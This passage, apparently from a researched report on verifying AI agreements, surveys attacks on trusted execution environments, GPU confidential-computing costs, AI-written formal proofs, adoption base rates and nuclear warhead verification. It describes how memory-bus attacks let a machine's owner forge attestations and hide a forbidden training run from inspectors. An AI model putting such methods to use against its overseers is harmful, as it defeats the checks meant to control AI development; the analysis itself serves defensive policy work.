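The WireTap attack took 45 minutes to extract a key from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully trusted. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the researchers could then decrypt data on two blockchain networks that relied on SGX and fake proofs of storage on a third.

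Battering RAM and WireTap work only on servers with an older type of memory, but TEE.fail works on current ones. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD TEEs*, TEE.fail also lets an attacker run AI programs without protection while Nvidia's attestation still passes. The attacker doesn't have to break the Nvidia chip, because Nvidia's system relies on the processor beside it.

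DDRop went further by changing protected data. It was the first such attack to do this on an up-to-date TDX machine, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) made a virtual machine with a backdoor pass attestation as a trusted one, even with TDX's stronger, optional memory protection switched on.

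Intel and AMD answered that physical attacks fall outside their threat models, the lists of attacks their products are meant to withstand. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the position the company took on the two earlier attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix and points to a technical paper that had already excluded such attacks, so AMD didn't change its promise in response to the attack. But the industry sells these products as protection from the cloud provider, whose staff can open the servers. Schneier writes that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

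Early SGX chips protected at most a few hundred megabytes of memory and could check that its contents were up to date. Intel and AMD left this check out of their current server designs so that they could protect much larger memories. This made the technology practical for cloud servers but weaker against physical attack. The Battering RAM researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that a defence would need a fundamental redesign of memory encryption.

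AMD does repair physical weaknesses when an update is enough. In December 2025 it released an update for an attack on its security processor, although AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* places that attack outside the threat model too. But new memory encryption requires new chips. AMD took almost three years to get from the SEVered attack to chips with SEV-SNP. The same interval from autumn 2025 would end in 2028, if the makers decide to build such chips, and they have given no sign of this in their replies so far.

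### Performance and deployment on AI chips

The protection slows AI chips very little when engineers set it up well. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared protected and ordinary runs on the same server with eight B200 chips. Protection made serving a 229-billion-parameter model about 1.5% slower on four chips and 3% slower on eight. Calculations inside each chip ran at full speed, and the loss came from encrypting commands and the traffic between chips. With unmodified serving software, the loss on a single chip was 35 to 39%, because the software kept waiting for small encrypted transfers. Patches reduced the loss to below 1%.

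Results on the older H100 vary more. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured losses of 4 to 8%. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) measured an overhead of 1.18 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 1.21 for a 30-billion-parameter one on an H100 rented from Google's cloud. Both are far below FlashProve's 72. They advise customers to reserve 15 to 25% extra capacity.

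Training slows down more because the chips exchange more data. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 10 to 13% on eight chips, or 24% with a coarser number format. A 10 to 13% slowdown would add $17 million to $23 million to the cost of the $174 million training run in the previous section, compared with at least $12.5 billion for a zero-knowledge proof of every step.

That estimate is optimistic, because such a run needs thousands of servers and the measurements cover only one. On the tested system, confidential computing blocks the direct route from an AI chip to the network. Data has to pass through the main processor, over an encrypted path that carries about 10 gigabytes a second per chip, compared with 50 for a typical network link. A new standard for connecting devices securely would restore the direct route, but the hardware and driver support for that system had not shipped as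 of June 2026. Protected training at the largest scale is therefore at an earlier milestone than protected inference.

Chip makers have also traded some protection for speed. NVIDIA, for example, offers a mode for servers with eight H100 or H200 chips that leaves the links between the chips unencrypted. A hospital renting a server may accept this, since someone would have to tap the links inside the machine to read the data. An inspector who suspects the machine's owner has more reason to object, because the owner has physical access to those links.

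Customers can now rent protected AI chips from large cloud companies. NVIDIA supports this protection on the H100, H200 and B200, and on the H20 and H800, which it designed for sale in China under US export rules. Many of the chips that an international agreement would cover therefore already have the basic hardware, although operators have to switch the protection on.

### Criminals, cloud operators and states

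Trusted execution environments give useful protection against remote criminals. Someone who breaks into a server over the internet can't attach a device to its memory, and a software attack such as Foreshadow works only until the owner installs the update. The main danger is a flaw that the criminal knows about and the maker doesn't. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence of TEE.fail being used outside research, although attacks that leave few traces could easily go unreported.

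A cloud operator can use both software and physical attacks. The three software attacks on AMD in 2026 all assumed a malicious operator. An operator can also keep an old flaw exploitable by delaying updates, until customers start rejecting outdated machines. A reputable company has a lot to lose from being caught, so the technology still helps it show customers that it isn't casually reading their data. The technology gives less assurance against individual employees. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, says that data-centre maintenance staff or a government surveillance programme could carry out that attack without leaving a trace.

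A state that owns the machine has unlimited time with it, and the equipment costs almost nothing. Unlike the other attackers, a state hiding a forbidden training run already has the data and the model, so it only needs false attestations to show an inspector. TEE.fail and DDRop both let it produce these on its own servers.

An inspector could make cheating harder by registering every machine's key in advance, so that one stolen key could not stand in for a whole data centre. Extracting all the keys would still be well within a state's means. 100,000 AI chips fit into about 12,500 servers, and if extracting each server's key took 45 minutes, as it did for WireTap, twenty teams working around the clock could finish in about three weeks. The real time could be quite different, since WireTap targeted older machines and the estimate leaves out the time needed to fit the device.

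A government could also order a chip maker based in its own country to certify a false key. Trusted execution environments are therefore still not ready for use between rivals, 32 years after Yee's thesis and 11 years after SGX shipped. To address this, proposals for AI agreements include tamper-evident enclosures and separate monitoring devices, which would have to work even when the chip's own attestation is false.

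## Formal verification: half a century in specialist use, now changed by AI

Tony Hoare published general rules for proving programs correct in 1969. Railway engineers first relied on such proofs 20 to 29 years later, and verified code reached ordinary web browsers after 48 years. The main obstacle was the expense of having experts write the proofs by hand. In 2026 AI systems took over much of that writing, so past costs are now a poor guide to future ones.

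### A proof about three lines of code

A program's specification usually consists of a precondition, which must hold before the program runs, and a postcondition, which must hold afterwards. Software such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq) checks every step of the proof that the program meets its specification.

This program swaps two numbers without using any spare storage:

1. x := x + y
2. y := x − y
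3. x := x − y

The precondition is that x = a and y = b, for any numbers a and b. The postcondition is that x = b and y = a. Hoare's rule for assignments works backwards. For a statement to be true after "x := x − y", it must be true beforehand with x − y written in place of x.

- Before line 3, we need x − y = b and y = a.
- Before line 2, we write x − y in place of y. This gives x − (x − y) = b, which simplifies to y = b, and x − y = a.
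- Before line 1, we write x + y in place of x. This gives y = b and (x + y) − y = a, which simplifies to x = a.

This is the precondition, so the program swaps every possible pair of numbers.

A computer can do all of that without help, but loops are harder. To verify a program that adds up a list of any length, someone has to find an invariant, a statement that is true after every round of the loop. Here it could be "the total equals the sum of the items read so far". A large program needs thousands of invariants, and a change to the code can break many of them.

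The proof also assumes that x and y are different places in memory. If both names refer to the same place and it holds 5, line 1 changes it to 10 and line 2 changes it to 0. C programs often have two names for one place. Separation logic, which handles this well, dates only from around 2001. Iris, a framework that extends it to programs with several tasks running at once, came out in 2015.

In model checking, which two research groups invented independently around 1981, a computer explores every state that a system can reach. Two traffic lights with three colours each have nine combinations, so a computer can easily check that both are never green together. But the number of states doubles with each extra on-off component, and 300 components have more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Later methods made model checking practical for parts of chips by handling many states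 at once.

### Chips, trains, compilers and browsers

Robert Floyd showed in 1967 how to prove properties of flowcharts, and Hoare turned the idea into rules for program text. James King's 1969 thesis at Carnegie Mellon already described a working verifier for small programs.

Chip makers got a strong commercial reason to use proofs in 1994, when a mathematician discovered that Intel's Pentium processor made errors in some divisions. Replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million. In 1995, AMD commissioned a proof of the division method in its next processor. Intel also began proving that its arithmetic circuits were correct.

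Railways had started using formal verification earlier. From 1989 a partly proved system controlled trains on the RER A line in Paris. The city's driverless Line 14 opened in 1998 with about 86,000 lines of safety-critical code, which its developers wrote by refining a specification step by step and proving each step correct. They reported finding no bugs in that code after completing the proofs.

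Researchers then turned to more general software. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) dates CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that it translates programs correctly, to 2005. In a later study, researchers spent six years of processor time trying to make CompCert produce wrong code. According to a passage quoted on the seL4 project's website, it was the only compiler they tested in which they found no such error. seL4, finished in 2009, is the small core of an operating system and keeps programs isolated from each other.

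Amazon's cloud engineers began checking the designs of their storage and database services in 2011. In 2017 Firefox began using verified code to agree on encryption keys with websites, and Chrome soon did something similar. Microsoft is now verifying new code in the cryptographic library used by Windows and its Azure cloud, according to Microsoft Research's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* (2026).

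| Milestone | Event | Years after Hoare's 1969 paper |
|---|---|---|
| First working code | King's program verifier, 1969 | 0 |
| First real use | RER A in 1989, or Line 14 in 1998 | 20 or 29 |
| Routine use | Verified cryptography in Firefox, 2017 | 48 |
| Use between rivals | None known | More than 57 |

If we count proofs about chips, routine use of formal verification began in the mid-1990s, about 26 years after Hoare's paper. Formal verification should suit rivals better than secure chips do, because each side can check a proof on its own computers without trusting whoever wrote it. But each side also has to confirm that the verified program is the one running, which still requires attestation, with its weaknesses.

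### What stays outside the proof

Experts also make mistakes in specifications. In February 2026, Symbolic Software (2026) reported three bugs in the verified part of libcrux, a cryptography library. Two were in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, and the third was in a correctness proof.

The software that a verified program runs on can also have bugs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified data-compression program with many unusual inputs, which revealed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the support code that every Lean program needs. The checker can be wrong too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a past bug in Lean of the kind that can let a false proof through.

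Most proofs describe the values a program computes and ignore how long it takes. Suppose a password check compares letters one by one and stops at the first mismatch. It always gives the right answer, so it meets the obvious specification. But an attacker who measures the response time can learn how many letters were right and guess the password letter by letter. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks of 2018 used timing to read secrets through flaws in processors. Proofs about software normally assume that the processor is sound.

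### 375 lines per person per year

The seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, according to Trustworthy Systems, the Australian group that built it. The team verified 7,500 lines of the C, but not the assembly or start-up code. Their proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for every line of verified code, and the whole project took about 25 person-years.

*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the proof alone at about 20 person-years. That is 375 verified lines per person per year, or fewer than two per working day. At the same rate, a program of a million lines would take about 2,700 person-years. A second kernel would have taken less work, because the team spent much of its time on reusable tools and proof libraries.

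CompCert took about six person-years and 100,000 lines of proof. Iris proofs are even more demanding. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) reports that a single one can take an expert hours or even days. Line 14 had over ten times as much verified code as seL4. Line 14's developers designed the code for proof, and tools could do most of the proof steps automatically.

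seL4 was cheap for safety-critical software. *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post from the seL4 side, cites an estimate of $1,000 per line for a traditional high-assurance kernel. It puts seL4's cost well below that, but still at two to three times the cost of ordinary software. A company that can fix bugs after release has little reason to pay the difference, especially since each update may require new proofs at further cost.

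Kan and colleagues blame the delay more on having to write proofs by hand than on limitations of the theory. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* adds that some older languages lack the necessary tools, and that developers may not adopt verified code even when it exists. Missing theory was an obstacle for programs with shared memory until the 2000s. But the events of 2026 support Kan and colleagues' explanation, because once AI could write the proofs, the amount of verified software grew enormously within months without a comparable advance in theory.

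### How AI changed the cost

In 2025 AI could complete many proof steps but still needed an expert to direct it. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, as surprisingly good at such proofs, with the author acting as its project manager. Benchmark scores rose quickly from there:

| Date | Task | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 340 theorems from seL4, with GPT-4 | 27% |
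| September 2025 | Writing verified code from specifications | 82% in Dafny, 27% in Lean |
| February 2026 | 77 classical algorithms | 40% in Dafny, 8% in Lean |
| February 2026 | 660 theorems from seL4, with a small specialised model | 52% |
| July 2026 | 4,257 lemmas (intermediate theorems) from the core of Iris | 100% |

The results for September 2025 come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), and those for classical algorithms from *AlgoVeri* (2026). Scores are higher in Dafny because its solver fills in many small steps that an author has to spell out in Lean. *A benchmark for vericoding* also reports that success on an older Dafny test rose from 68% to 96% in just over a year. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that the 96% counts every problem that at least one model solved and that the best single model reached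 89%, so the rise overstates the progress of any one model.

For the Iris result, Kan and colleagues gave Claude Code one lemma at a time. Rocq checked each attempt and returned the exact error, and the agent could try up to 30 times. The system blocked shortcuts such as skipping a proof or adding an axiom that assumed the answer. But human experts had already chosen the lemmas and published proofs of them, which the model may have seen in training. The agent also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet converted from Rocq to Lean. This is somewhat better evidence of its ability, although Rocq versions of those lemmas existed too.

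Projects on existing software with no earlier proof are more convincing. In October 2026 Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported security proofs, made with the company Theorem, for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude proved that 239 test programs built on these libraries never crash or misuse memory on any input under 64 megabytes. This took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proofs at about 180 million lines, 900 times as many as seL4's. But the property proved is much weaker than seL4's, since a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. The proofs also assume a simplified computer that runs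 one task at a time.

In November, Google DeepMind proved a stronger set of properties for the library behind the messaging app Signal, again in its compiled form (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, *AlphaProof Code*, 2026). It proved, for example, that someone who steals a user's current keys cannot read earlier messages. Its AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof.

Between these two projects, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 published a proof about a complete Linux program for x86 processors, the type in most PCs and servers. Leip (2026) writes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that the work began in mid-September, about six weeks before publication. The proof assumes a particular processor model and no interference from outside the program, and it allows the program to crash during start-up.

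Reports of time saved vary widely:

- Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified a safety checker for Move, a language for blockchain programs, in 27 working days. According to Lean (2026), the estimate without AI was five to six months, so the work went four to five times faster.
- The blockchain company Category spent four person-weeks on a proof in July 2025. Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* estimates that AI could now do more than 95% of it.
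- Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would need 132,800 hours to convert a 166-page mathematics paper from OpenAI into Lean. OpenAI did it in 17 hours.

Cook's figures compare hours of human labour with hours on the clock, which gives an 8,000-fold saving. Many copies of a model can work at the same time, so the saving in cost was probably much smaller. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) gives a rough price for seL4. At $12.60 per goal, the average for one AI agent on standard tests, seL4's 70,000 to 140,000 proof goals would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million in model fees. If a person-year costs $200,000, the original 20 person-years cost $4 million. On those assumptions, AI makes the proof two to four times cheaper. The larger gain is in time, which could fall from years to weeks.

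### The specification becomes the bottleneck

*Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) points out that AI can write proofs without supervision because the proof checker rejects invalid ones. Nothing comparable checks whether a specification matches what people intended. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) therefore argues that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions.

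For example, *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a proof that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that leaves the data unchanged would also satisfy this specification, so someone has to add a requirement about the compressed format or its size.

The fastest progress has come where the specification was simple or already existed. For example, "never crashes" means much the same for every program. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* was able to generate correctness specifications for 1,276 translated statements automatically because each translation only had to match its original. Theorem Labs estimates that verifying them by hand would have taken 2.5 person-years. By contrast, an inspection tool needs a specification of honest reporting, which the parties to an agreement would have to negotiate.

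People also have to read what the proof takes for granted. Chaudhuri and colleagues' proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. That is far less than 6.5 million, but a reviewer who read 100 lines an hour would still need 260 hours, or about six and a half working weeks. The company Succinct found mistakes in this part of its own work when it verified the mathematics behind its system VEIL. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* recommends building custom review tools early, because the team found most of the problems only after building them.

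### The software around a model, and the model itself

These methods suit much of the software that AI verification would need. Developers could verify the program that checks a cryptographic proof, as FlashProve's developers did, or the operating system of a monitoring device. They could also prove that the software running a model never lets the model open a network connection. That proof can cover every possible output without examining the model's internals, so the model's size doesn't matter.

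Proving how the model itself behaves is much harder. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified neural networks for a prototype system that prevents aircraft collisions. They proved that, when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, most of the networks never indicate that there is no danger. This property is useful and covers a wide range of situations, but each network had only 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Each neuron either passes on its input or outputs zero, so 300 neurons can form up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns. Newer tools rule out many patterns at once by calculating upper and lower limits for each neuron, but these limits get looser with every layer.

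For larger networks, researchers mostly prove that small changes to a given image won't change the network's answer. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes image classifiers with a few million parameters. Tools proved many of the listed cases in under 40 seconds each and left others undecided. The competition has also used VGG-16, a classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of its test cases let only a single pixel change. Statistical methods work on classifiers with several hundred million parameters, but their guarantee has a small chance of being wrong and applies to a version of the classifier that averages its answers over many noisy copies of the image.

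Llama 4 Maverick, the 400-billion-parameter model from earlier sections, is nearly 3,000 times the size of VGG-16. Better tools and AI-written proofs may narrow that gap, but they won't provide a specification of what to prove. "No pixel changes by more than 1%" is easy to write as mathematics, whereas nobody has a mathematical definition of a reply that helps someone build a weapon. A developer could use a second neural network to classify the replies, but the proof would then depend on that network's accuracy. The property may also be false, since a model that gives a harmful answer to just one prompt can't be proven never to give one.

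## Turning five histories into a base rate

The median time from first construction was 20 years to first real use and 28 years to routine use across the five technologies. The individual lags ranged from 3 to 31 years for first real use and from 12 to 48 for routine use. A forecaster can use the medians as a base rate, meaning a starting estimate from comparable past cases, but five cases leave a lot of room for error.

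| Technology | Problem posed | First construction | First real use | Routine use | Years from construction to first real use | Years from construction to routine use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully homomorphic encryption | 1978 | 2009 | 2020 | 2021 | 11 | 12 |
| Secure multi-party computation | 1982 | 1987 | 2008 | 2015 | 21 | 28 |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | 1985 | 1985 | 2016 | 2020 | 31 | 35 |
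| Trusted execution environments | 1987 | 1994 | 1997 | 2007 | 3 | 13 |
| Formal verification | 1967 | 1969 | 1989 | 2017 | 20 | 48 |
| Median | | | | | 20 | 28 |

Several of these dates are debatable, but changing them barely moves the median time to first real use. If the anonymous attestation standard of 2004 counts as the first real use of zero-knowledge proofs, their lag falls from 31 years to 19, but the median falls by only one year. If formal verification's first real use was Line 14 of the Paris metro in 1998, the median rises to 21. The median time to routine use is less stable. It is 26 years if proofs about chips count as routine use of formal verification, and 34 if every technology has to meet a stricter test, such as ordinary cloud use for trusted execution environments or an ordinary phone app for zero-knowledge proofs.

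### How much the start date matters

Moving the start date changes the medians far more than any dispute about the date of first use. The next table keeps the same end dates and counts from three start dates. The latest start date is that of the last big advance the first users relied on. For homomorphic encryption this is the BFV scheme of 2012, for multi-party computation the Fairplay software of 2004, and for zero-knowledge proofs the Pinocchio system of 2013. Trusted execution environments and formal verification keep their old start dates because neither has an obvious late breakthrough. Later dates for them could only shorten the medians further.

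| Counting from | Median years to first real use | Median years to routine use |
|---|---|---|
| Problem posed | 26 | 35 |
| First construction | 20 | 28 |
| Last big advance before use | 4 | 11 |

The same histories therefore support a forecast of 4 years or 26. The short figure applies only to a technology that needs no further breakthrough, but it is still a useful minimum. None of the five reached real use less than three years after its last breakthrough. Even if FlashProve, the language-model prover published in November 2026, needs no further breakthrough, it would have to reach real use before late 2029 to be faster than all of them.

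### What five cases can support

Suppose a sixth technology appears, and nothing known in advance suggests that it will be faster or slower than the other five. Statisticians call such cases exchangeable, which means that every ranking of the six lags is equally likely. The sixth technology therefore has a one in six chance of being the fastest, which would mean beating the 3 years that trusted execution environments took.

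The same reasoning covers the other lags. If we line up the five known lags from shortest to longest, the new one is equally likely to fall in any of six places: below them all, above them all, or in one of the four gaps between them. With n past cases, the chance that the new lag is shorter than the k-th shortest is k/(n+1). The new technology has a two in six chance of reaching real use within 11 years, three in six within 20, four in six within 21 and five in six within 31. This rule doesn't assume that the lags follow a bell curve or any other particular shape.

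The next technology has only a two in three chance of taking between 3 and 31 years, the range between the fastest and slowest of the five past cases. We would need 19 past cases for the range between the fastest and slowest to have a 90% chance of containing the next one.

Estimating the typical lag is easier than predicting a single one. If the five technologies are a random draw from a larger class, the median lag of that class lies between 3 and 31 years with 94% confidence. It would fall outside that range only if the five lags were all above it or all below it, which is as likely as five coin tosses all landing the same way (2 chances in 32). For the narrower range of 11 to 21 years, the confidence is about 63%.

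### Forecasts for a technology that already exists

Most forecasts concern a technology that has already existed for some years without coming into use. Those years rule out the shortest lags, so the forecaster has to consider only the longer ones. Let F(x) be the chance that a technology reaches real use by age x. For a technology of age a that is still unused, the chance of real use within the next t years is:

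P(arrives within t | not arrived by age a) = (F(a + t) − F(a)) / (1 − F(a))

The numerator is the chance of arriving in the next t years, and the denominator is the chance of still being unused today. With the values of F from the five cases:

| Present age | Real use by age | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | (2/6 − 1/6) / (1 − 1/6) | 20% |
| 11 | 20 | (3/6 − 2/6) / (1 − 2/6) | 25% |
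| 11 | 21 | (4/6 − 2/6) / (1 − 2/6) | 50% |
| 20 | 31 | (5/6 − 3/6) / (1 − 3/6) | 67% |

One extra year doubles the chance from 25% to 50% because two of the five technologies happen to have lags of 20 and 21 years. With so few cases, the results are rough, and a jump at any one age, such as 21, is little evidence that the age is special.

For proof of training, an AI example, the estimate depends on the start date. If the technology began in 2024 with Kaizen, which proved training steps for an image-recognition network, it is two years old. Linear interpolation between the known values of F then gives a 16% chance of first real use within five years, 27% within ten and 64% within twenty. But succinct proofs from 1992 can already prove any computation in principle, including a training run. If they count as the first construction, the technology is 34 years old, which is longer than any of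 the five lags, so the formula can't give an estimate. Starting in 2024 seems more sensible because Kaizen tackled training directly, but it relies on a looser definition than the one used for the other five dates.

### Which way the errors push

All five technologies are on the list because they succeeded, which makes success look more certain than it was. Cryptography has many dead ends. In *Elliptic Curve Cryptography*, Koblitz, Koblitz and Menezes recall the knapsack encryption schemes of the late 1970s, which attackers broke within a few years. In 1989 Neal Koblitz proposed another method, using more complicated curves that he expected to be at least as secure as simpler ones. In 1994 three researchers showed that many of the complicated curves were much easier to break. Three of the five successes reached real use within 20 years. If each success had one equally promising counterpart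 that nobody ever used, the real rate would be three in ten.

Leaving out unfinished cases also makes lags look too short. Zero-knowledge proofs are the only one of the five technologies to have reached use between rivals of any kind, which took 31 years and came with Zcash. Ignoring the other four would suggest that such use takes 31 years. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, counts each unfinished case up to its present age. Homomorphic encryption is only 17 years old, so it drops out before year 31. Four technologies reached year 31 and one of them succeeded then, so the estimated chance of use between rivals by that age is one in four. The data can't support an estimate of when the others would reach it.

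The lag to routine use is also shorter for technologies first constructed later: 48 years for 1969, 35 for 1985, 28 for 1987, 13 for 1994 and 12 for 2009. Chance alone would produce this exact order one time in 120. Technologies may be reaching users faster, but the 2026 cut-off would create some of this pattern anyway. A technology first constructed in 2009 can have a finished lag only if it reached routine use within 17 years, and slower ones from the same period haven't reached it yet. The pattern is also weaker if proofs about chips count as routine use, because formal verification's lag then falls to 26 years.

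The five cases aren't independent either. Four of them reached routine use between 2015 and 2021, although their first constructions were up to 40 years apart. They all benefited from faster computers, and some shared people and companies. Silvio Micali helped found the study of both zero-knowledge proofs and multi-party computation, and Intel makes both trusted execution environments and the Heracles chip for homomorphic encryption. This dependence makes the median less certain without biasing it up or down. If the correlation between each pair of lags were 0.5, the five cases would give as much information about the average as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent cases.

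First users also tend to choose easy tasks, such as looking up a password or finding the price in a sugar beet auction. A harder task, such as proving a whole training run, will probably take longer than the median.

Secrecy, by contrast, could make the recorded lags too long, because the first recorded use may not be the first use. *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, which describes trials at the avionics company Rockwell Collins, notes that companies have less need than researchers to publicise such work. Governments can be even more secretive. Specialists at the US National Security Agency (NSA) had been interested in elliptic curve cryptography since the 1980s, but according to Koblitz and colleagues, outsiders first learned of this interest in December 1995. Hidden early uses could shorten the lags for chips and formal verification by some years. They are less likely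 to matter for a new cryptographic method that was still too slow for anyone to use. On balance, 20 years is more likely to be too short than too long for the kind of proof that AI governance needs, before any adjustment for faster progress.

### Seventeen years for ordinary software

In 1985 Samuel Redwine and William Riddle published a similar count for software technologies, including Unix, compilers and formal verification. They divided each history into six phases, from basic research to popularization, and dated the event that ended each phase. *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security* (Locklear, 2019) reports that they found technologies took 11 to 23 years to become popular, with an average of 17.

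Accounts of the study differ on where those 17 years begin. Locklear's summary starts with basic research. *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering* (Pfleeger, 1998) starts with concept formulation, which begins once there is a key idea or a clear statement of the problem. That starting point is close to "problem posed" in the first table, and popularization is close to routine use. From problem posed to routine use, the five verification technologies took 36 years on average, about twice as long as Redwine and Riddle's software.

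The start date matters just as much in their data. Once developers had a working technology, it took another 7.5 years on average to become widely available, less than half of the full 17 years.

Redwine and Riddle's average probably understates the true lag, because many of their cases were unfinished. Of the 14 technologies whose progress Locklear lists, only six had reached the last phase by 1985. Formal verification was still in the fifth phase, in which people outside the original group try the technology. It eventually took at least 26 years to reach routine use, longer than the 23 years Redwine and Riddle gave for their longest case.

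They also used "technology" loosely, as Pfleeger points out. Their list includes a US Air Force regulation on buying software, which spreads because people are ordered to follow it, not because programmers find it useful. The 1994 *Scientific American* article *Software's Chronic Crisis* gave a similar figure of 18 years, but this may not be independent evidence. Redwine and Riddle thought it would be difficult, if not impossible, to predict one technology's timeline from those of others. Their study therefore supports the general claim that such technologies take decades, but it doesn't support predicting a date for any particular system.

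### Sixteen years to trust elliptic curves

Elliptic curve cryptography is a useful comparison because high overhead did not delay its adoption. It lets two people agree on a secret key over a line that others can overhear. They start from a public point P on a curve. Adding P to itself x times, using a special rule for adding points, gives another point, Q. Computing Q is quick even when x is enormous, but working out x from P and Q is extremely slow. For well-chosen curves with n points, the best known attack takes about √n steps, so attacking a curve with about 2²⁵⁶ points would take about 2¹²⁸ steps. RSA, the established method, needs much longer keys for the same security, which is a disadvantage on small devices such as smart cards.

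Victor Miller and Neal Koblitz independently proposed elliptic curve cryptography in 1985. By Koblitz and colleagues' account, it took sixteen years to go from widespread mistrust to almost unquestioned acceptance. The NSA declared it secure enough for US government communications in 1995, ten years after the proposal. In 1997, the company that sold RSA was still warning customers that elliptic curves put their data at too much risk. The elliptic curve method for digital signatures entered industry and government standards in 1999 and 2000.

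The overhead rule from the first section would have predicted no wait, since the new method already had lower overhead than the old one where memory was scarce. Much of the sixteen years went into earning trust and overcoming a commercial rival. For AI verification, this means people may wait years to adopt a proof system after its overhead becomes acceptable, particularly if they stand to lose a lot when it fails.

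Trust doesn't always take that long. From 2001, cryptographers welcomed a related family of methods, pairing-based cryptography, almost immediately, even though it relied on the kind of curve that designers had avoided since a 1991 attack. The comparison has limits, because Koblitz and two colleagues describe acceptance among researchers and standards bodies rather than real use. Two of the three also helped develop elliptic curve cryptography and had a stake in its success.

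### Equipment for checking nuclear warheads

None of the five technologies has been used between rival states, so that use needs a separate reference class. The closest comparison is equipment that confirms an object is a nuclear warhead, or contains material from one, without revealing the weapon's design. According to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), no arms control treaty has used such equipment.

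*Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, traces research on the problem back to Field Test 34, a 1967 US exercise in which inspectors tried to tell real weapons from fakes while the organisers recorded how much classified information the inspectors saw. The central device in later work is an information barrier. A paper by the UK and Norway for the 2010 Review Conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty describes it as a device that compares a measurement with agreed criteria and shows only a pass or a fail.

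From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on a system of this kind for plutonium. Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, describes a large closed box that answers three questions about whatever the owner puts inside:

1. Is there plutonium in the container? The box looks for the gamma rays that plutonium gives off.
2. Is it weapons-grade? The energies of the gamma rays show the mix of plutonium isotopes.
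3. Is there more than an agreed amount? The box estimates the mass by counting neutrons.

The inspector sees a green or red light for each question. Opening the box shuts it down, so nobody can look at the raw measurements.

The three parties never settled how everyone could trust the box. If the IAEA supplied it, the United States or Russia would examine it first, using methods they wouldn't disclose, and might refuse to give it back. If they returned it, the IAEA would have to make sure they hadn't altered it. The parties agreed to design, build and test the equipment together, but the American and Russian governments ended the project in 2002, before the equipment was ready to use. Scientists from both countries kept working and demonstrated a prototype in 2009. Trusted execution environments raise the same problem of trust for an AI inspection.

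Technical problems are only part of the reason no treaty has used a device that identifies warheads. Past treaties between the United States and Russia limited missiles, submarines and bombers, which are large enough to count by satellite or on a visit, so they didn't need such a device. The last of those treaties has expired without a replacement. The nearest real use was under a 1993 agreement to turn uranium from Russian weapons into American reactor fuel. Monitors used measuring instruments, records and site visits to check that the uranium had been diluted, but they were following a material through a factory, not identifying warheads.

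States have accepted simpler equipment more readily. The IAEA's standard agreements have provided for seals and cameras at civilian nuclear sites since the early 1970s. But states can take decades to accept even a method that needs no new technology when it applies to weapons. The United Nations first proposed nuclear inspections in January 1946. The United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow when they negotiated a test ban in the early 1960s. They first accepted a detailed system of on-site inspections in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 41 years after the UN proposal.

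Newer designs use zero-knowledge methods. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes tracking warheads through encrypted database updates, with proofs that each change follows the treaty's rules. Its code is public. Mayhew and colleagues consider zero-knowledge methods promising, but warn that they are complex and unfamiliar to negotiators.

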